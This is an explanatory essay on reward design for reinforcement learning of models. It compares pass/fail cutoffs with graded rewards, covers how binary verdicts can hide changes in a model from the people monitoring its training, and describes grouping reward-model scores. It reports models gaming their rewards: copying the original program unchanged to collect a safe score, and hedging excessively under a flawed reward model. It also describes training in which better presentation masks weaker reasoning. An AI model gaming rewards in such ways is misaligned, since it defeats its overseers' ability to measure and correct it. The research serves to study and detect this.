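With a pass mark of 0.5, training encourages a barely acceptable answer as much as an excellent one. If barely acceptable answers are easier to produce, the reward doesn't push the model toward better ones. If all four answers pass, training neither encourages nor discourages any of them.

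The same happens if all four fail. With a pass mark of 0.5, a model that improves from 0.1 to 0.4 still gets no reward. A weak model therefore learns little under a strict cutoff, as does a strong model under a lenient one.

### Two cutoffs in an image task

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect directly. They trained a model to draw a box around an object in a photograph. The score was the area the predicted and correct boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect box scores 1. Since this score is calculated from the known correct box, the experiment involved no human grades and none of the errors that raters or reward models make.

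The researchers trained one model on the full score and two on pass/fail versions, with cutoffs at 0.5 and 0.75. For the full score they used their own method, TailRL, which maximizes the log-probability of exceeding a cutoff, averaged over every cutoff from 0 to 1. For the pass/fail scores they used MaxRL, which maximizes the log-probability of passing. TailRL reduces to MaxRL when the reward has only two values, so the comparison isolates the effect of the cutoff. The table shows the approximate share of test images on which each model's box met a given standard:

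| Overlap required in the test | Trained with cutoff at 0.5 | Trained with cutoff at 0.75 | Trained on full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 63% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 24% | 39% |

Each pass/fail model did as well as the full-score model at the cutoff it was trained with, but fell behind at stricter ones. Sampling more boxes per image during training did not close the gap. A team that knows exactly what standard it needs might therefore lose little by using pass/fail. The stricter cutoff was the better choice here, since training with it did not hurt performance on the easiest test.

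A strict cutoff works only if the model sometimes passes. In another of the team's experiments, a small model had to find the shortest path through a maze, and the weakest starting version succeeded in about 0.012 percent of attempts. The model made 16 attempts at each maze, so if only a shortest path had counted as a pass, at least 99.8 percent of these groups of 16 would have had no success to learn from. The researchers instead gave partial credit for ending closer to the goal and for reaching it by a longer route.

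### A graded reward isn't always enough

Even with partial credit, GRPO and a similar method called RLOO did not learn reliably from the weakest starting models, while TailRL did. GRPO and RLOO also did worse than TailRL on the image task, even though they trained on the full score and sampled 1,024 boxes per image, compared with 16 for TailRL.

GRPO and RLOO maximize the average reward, while TailRL gives extra weight to high scores that few answers reach. It divides the credit for each part of the score scale equally among the answers that exceed it. In the example with four answers, only the best one exceeds 0.55, so it gets all the credit for the range from 0.55 to 0.95. After subtracting the average, the pushes on the four answers are −0.19, −0.10, −0.05 and 0.35, so training encourages only the best answer.

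The difference was largest when Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a language model to make programs run faster. The reward was 0 for an incorrect program and the speedup for a correct one, so returning the original program unchanged gave a reward of 1. With GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to copy the original. More than 98 percent of its programs were correct, but its average reward stayed just below 1. With TailRL, the model made more mistakes but reached an average reward of 2.92.

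A graded reward can still train a model to give safe, mediocre answers. The researchers also did not test the two image cutoffs with GRPO, the more common method, so a cutoff could do more or less harm with that method.

### What pass/fail verdicts can hide

A pass/fail reward can also hide changes in the model from the people monitoring its training. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats each verdict as a comparison between an unreported score and a cutoff, so multiplying every score's distance from the cutoff by the same positive number leaves every verdict unchanged.

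Suppose four answers are scored on a single criterion, such as whether a solution explains its steps, with a pass cutoff at 0. They score −1, −0.4, 0.2 and 1. If training multiplies these scores by 1.5, they become −1.5, −0.6, 0.3 and 1.5. The failures get worse and the passes get better, but two answers still fail and two still pass. Training could also move the scores closer to the cutoff, so that excellent answers become barely acceptable, without changing the pass rate.

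A third grade can reveal the stretch. Suppose the judge marks the criterion as partly met between −0.5 and 0 and as not met below −0.5. The second answer then drops from "partly met" to "not met", because its score falls from −0.4 to −0.6. If the scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 before the stretch, the shares change as follows:

| Grade | Before | After stretching by 1.5 |
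|---|---|---|
| Met | 69% | 69% |
| Partly met | 15% | 11% |
| Not met | 16% | 20% |

The pass rate shows only that the cutoff is half a standard deviation below the mean, both before and after the stretch. The second cutoff is 1 standard deviation below the mean before the stretch and 0.83 after it. The two cutoffs are 0.5 points apart, so the standard deviation must have risen from 0.5/0.5 = 1 to 0.5/0.33 = 1.5.

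Cole proves that this works for any number of criteria if their scores are jointly normal and the cutoffs stay fixed. Under those assumptions, a fourth or fifth grade adds no further protection against stretching. Without normality, a third grade still fixes a second point on the scale, but changes within a grade can go undetected.

### Constructed tests and real training runs

Cole tested the idea on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to MATH and SciBench problems. A larger Qwen model judged each answer on seven criteria, so these grades did not come from people either. Cole fitted a normal model to the scores and stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, which gave 14 tests across the two problem sets.

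None of the 14 stretches changed the pass/fail verdicts, as the theory requires. With three grades and 1,024 answers, a statistical test at the 5 percent level had at least 96.5 percent power to detect each stretch. This figure is an upper limit on what a team monitoring its own training could achieve, because the test used the exact distributions before and after each stretch, which the team would have to estimate.

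The judge's cutoffs also seemed to shift during training on both problem sets. This weakens the result, because a change in the share of "partly met" grades could come from the judge instead of the model.

Cole also modeled ordinary improvement as a change in one underlying ability that affects every criterion. This model roughly fit MATH and SciBench but failed on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where it predicted the grades less accurately than assuming no change. Cole suggests that medical tasks are so varied that the criteria improve separately. A monitor built on this model would therefore be unreliable for medical answers, but the failure doesn't refute the proof about the third grade, which doesn't need a single underlying ability.

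In ten training runs, Cole deliberately rewarded good presentation and penalized sound reasoning. All ten produced patterns of grades that ordinary improvement could not explain. Cole then searched four times for naturally occurring answers that would make the model worse while the grades looked exactly like ordinary improvement, and found none. The closest attempt Cole describes raised the reward by 3.07 points and lowered accuracy by 4.40 points, but Cole had required a loss of at least five. It is possible to construct a case where the grades completely hide the model's decline, but nobody has yet shown that ordinary training leads to one.

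Some harmful changes would remain hidden even with continuous scores. If a more confident style raises the score on each criterion in proportion to how strongly that score responds to real ability, the scores match those of a better model. Cole constructed two such cases with identical grades but predicted accuracy that differed by 18 percentage points. Detecting the difference requires outside evidence, such as checking answers against known solutions.

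Cole recommends rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 for "not met", "partly met" and "met". The study shows that three grades make certain changes easier to detect, but it did not compare a model trained on pass/fail rewards with one trained on three grades.

### When a reward model is too sensitive

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue for coarser rewards. They point out that many prompts have several equally good answers, while a reward model gives nearly every answer a different score. Training then favors some of these answers over others for no good reason. The researchers call this oversensitivity and measure reward models in two ways:

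Discriminative ability = probability that the better of two answers scores higher by more than a tolerance ε

Specificity = probability that two equally good answers score within ε of each other

Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Six of the answers below are right and two are wrong. The scores come from ArmoRM, a public reward model:

| Answer | Title won | Score |
|---|---|---|
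| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | 0.084 |
| Simona Halep | Women's singles | 0.074 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | 0.042 |
| Jack Sock | None | 0.035 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | 0.032 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | 0.031 |
| Martina Hingis | None | 0.031 |

The researchers set ε to 0.008. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 12 pairs. The right answer leads by more than ε in three of the pairs with Sock and four of the pairs with Hingis, so discriminative ability is 7/12, or 58 percent. Another 16 pairs contain equally good answers, 15 with two right answers and one with two wrong ones. Only three of these pairs (Strýcová and Hsieh, Farah and Cabal, and Sock and Hingis) are within ε of each other, so specificity is 3/16, or 19 percent.

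Training on these scores would push a model toward answering "Djokovic", although the other five winners are just as correct. That does little harm here. But if a reward model scores long, flattering or hedged answers slightly higher, the same process can make the trained model much more prone to giving them.

By luck, a median split would improve both measures here. It separates the top four answers from the bottom four, so the right answer wins in 8 of 12 pairs, and 8 of the 16 pairs of equally good answers get matching labels.

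### Grouping scores by their uncertainty

Viswanathan and colleagues instead group answers whose scores are too close for the reward model to distinguish reliably. They estimate the uncertainty with dropout, which randomly switches off a small share of a network's units. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score each answer four times with a different random 2 percent of the units switched off, and calculate how much the scores vary.
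2. For each pair of answers, use this variation to estimate the probability that their scores differ by less than a chosen amount, Δ.
3. Group the answers so that this probability is above a chosen minimum for every pair in a group.
4. Rank the groups by average score and use each group's rank as the reward for its answers.

For the reward model Skywork V1, two answers can share a group only if the probability that their scores differ by less than 10 (Δ) is at least 80 percent. Suppose each score has a standard deviation of 3. If two answers score 2 points apart, the probability is 97 percent, so they can share a group. If they score 8 points apart, it is 68 percent, so they must be in different groups.

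The method usually doesn't produce a pass/fail reward, because the number of groups depends on the scores. But it discards the size of the gaps between groups, since neighboring groups always differ by one.

The researchers compared this method with raw scores and a median split on a benchmark of prompts with several correct answers. Each cell gives discriminative ability and then specificity, in percent:

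| Reward model | Raw scores | Median split | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 67.6 / 60.4 | 97.4 / 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 67.3 / 60.1 | 96.0 / 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 66.5 / 59.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 65.7 / 58.7 | 85.4 / 56.0 |

For all four models, grouping raised the average of the two measures and the median split lowered it. The median split labels half the answers good whether one or six are correct, so it often gives equally good answers different labels and puts right and wrong answers under the same label.

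The gain for Skywork V1 is uncertain. In the main results, its average rose from 70.8 with raw scores to 74.9 with groups. But in the experiment that varied the number of dropout runs, the same model averaged only 70.9 with the usual four.

### Does grouping train better models?

To test whether grouping prevents exploitation, Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model with a known flaw. They trained it mainly on pairs in which one answer followed the instructions and the other didn't. In 20 percent of the pairs, the answers were equally correct, and the one labeled better contained more hedging words, such as "possibly". A language model trained on the raw scores hedged excessively and got worse at following instructions. A model trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept its performance on the task.

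They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, using the four public reward models in the table above. They tried two strengths of penalty for drifting from the starting model and tested the trained models on instruction following and two sets of math problems. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and they report no significant losses in the other 14.

These are the scores on MATH, the harder of the two problem sets, under the stronger penalty. They are percentages averaged over three runs, with standard deviations. The starting model scored 47.2.

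| Reward model | Raw scores | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

Grouping helped a lot with ArmoRM, where training on raw scores badly damaged the model. With the better reward models, the gains were under a point. The 18-point drop with Skywork V2 doesn't count as a significant loss because it came from one failed run out of three, which made the standard deviation very large. In this kind of failure, the model answers the worked examples in the prompt instead of the actual problem, and training on raw scores can cause it too.

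Across both penalties, the model finished above its starting MATH score in five of eight cases with raw scores and in four with grouped scores. On this test, grouping seems mainly to protect against a poor reward model and doesn't improve results much with a good one.

### Does quality come in a finite number of levels?

The theory behind grouping assumes that true quality has a limited number of levels, so many answers are equally good. Viswanathan and colleagues consider this realistic because people can perceive only so many differences. Their main proof uses two levels and assumes that the reward model's errors are too small to make a bad answer outscore a good one. If errors are spread evenly over the allowed range, the average of discriminative ability and specificity is at most 5/6 for raw scores, whatever the tolerance, and a perfect 1 for a cutoff halfway between the two levels.

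The assumption fits the Wimbledon prompt, where a player either won a title or didn't, much better than it fits an essay or a piece of advice. If quality varies continuously, two answers are almost never exactly equal, so specificity has almost nothing to measure and grouping can only hide real differences.

Limits on perception don't create separate levels, either. Suppose people notice a difference only when it exceeds 1 point. They would call answers at 0 and 0.8 equal, and also answers at 0.8 and 1.6, but they would prefer the answer at 1.6 to the one at 0. No set of groups can match all three judgments, because any boundary between 0 and 1.6 gives different rewards to two answers that people consider equal.

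The tests after training also suited the assumption, because math answers are right or wrong and a program can check whether an answer followed the instructions. These tests don't show whether grouping would improve a model's essays. The researchers acknowledge other limits, including that they used only one starting model and one training algorithm.

### Errors in rewards and errors in human grades

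These findings are compatible because the scores differ in accuracy. In the image task, every difference in the score was real, so a cutoff discarded useful information. Many differences between a reward model's scores are errors, so merging the closest scores can remove more error than information. The median split still did badly because it ignored how uncertain the scores were.

This is a poor argument for discarding human grades *before* training a reward model. Raters' random errors partly cancel out when a reward model learns from thousands of judgments, so fine grades can be useful even if each one is noisy. A reward model's errors don't cancel in the same way during reinforcement learning, because training pushes the model toward answers that the reward model overrates. Grouping the reward model's scores is also reversible, since the team still has the originals, whereas a reward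 model trained on two labels never learns from the grades. A team could train its reward model on full human grades, perhaps with learned cutoffs, and group the resulting scores afterward. Viswanathan and colleagues did not test that combination.

Converting graded labels to binary ones can also enlarge small differences between answers. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) used LLaMA 7B, a small and now very outdated model, to judge which of two answers was better. They first trained a preference model on the probabilities that LLaMA assigned, which were often close to 50 percent. The resulting model barely favored either answer. On helpfulness data, it gave the answer that people preferred an average probability of only 0.508. They therefore also tried a version that rounded every label to a clear win for one answer.

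Yang and colleagues compared the rounded version only with their own method, RLCD, which produces pairs by prompting for one good answer and one bad one. GPT-4 preferred RLCD's answers to the rounded version's 71 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the task, and to the original version's 71 to 85 percent of the time. Without a direct comparison between the rounded and original versions, the experiment can't show whether rounding helped.

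Rounding turns a slight preference into a certain one, whereas grouping would make it a tie. In one of the paper's examples, LLaMA gave two answers probabilities of 0.42 and 0.58, and rounding would record a clear preference for the second. Both answers helped the user damage someone's reputation, so a tie would have been more accurate.
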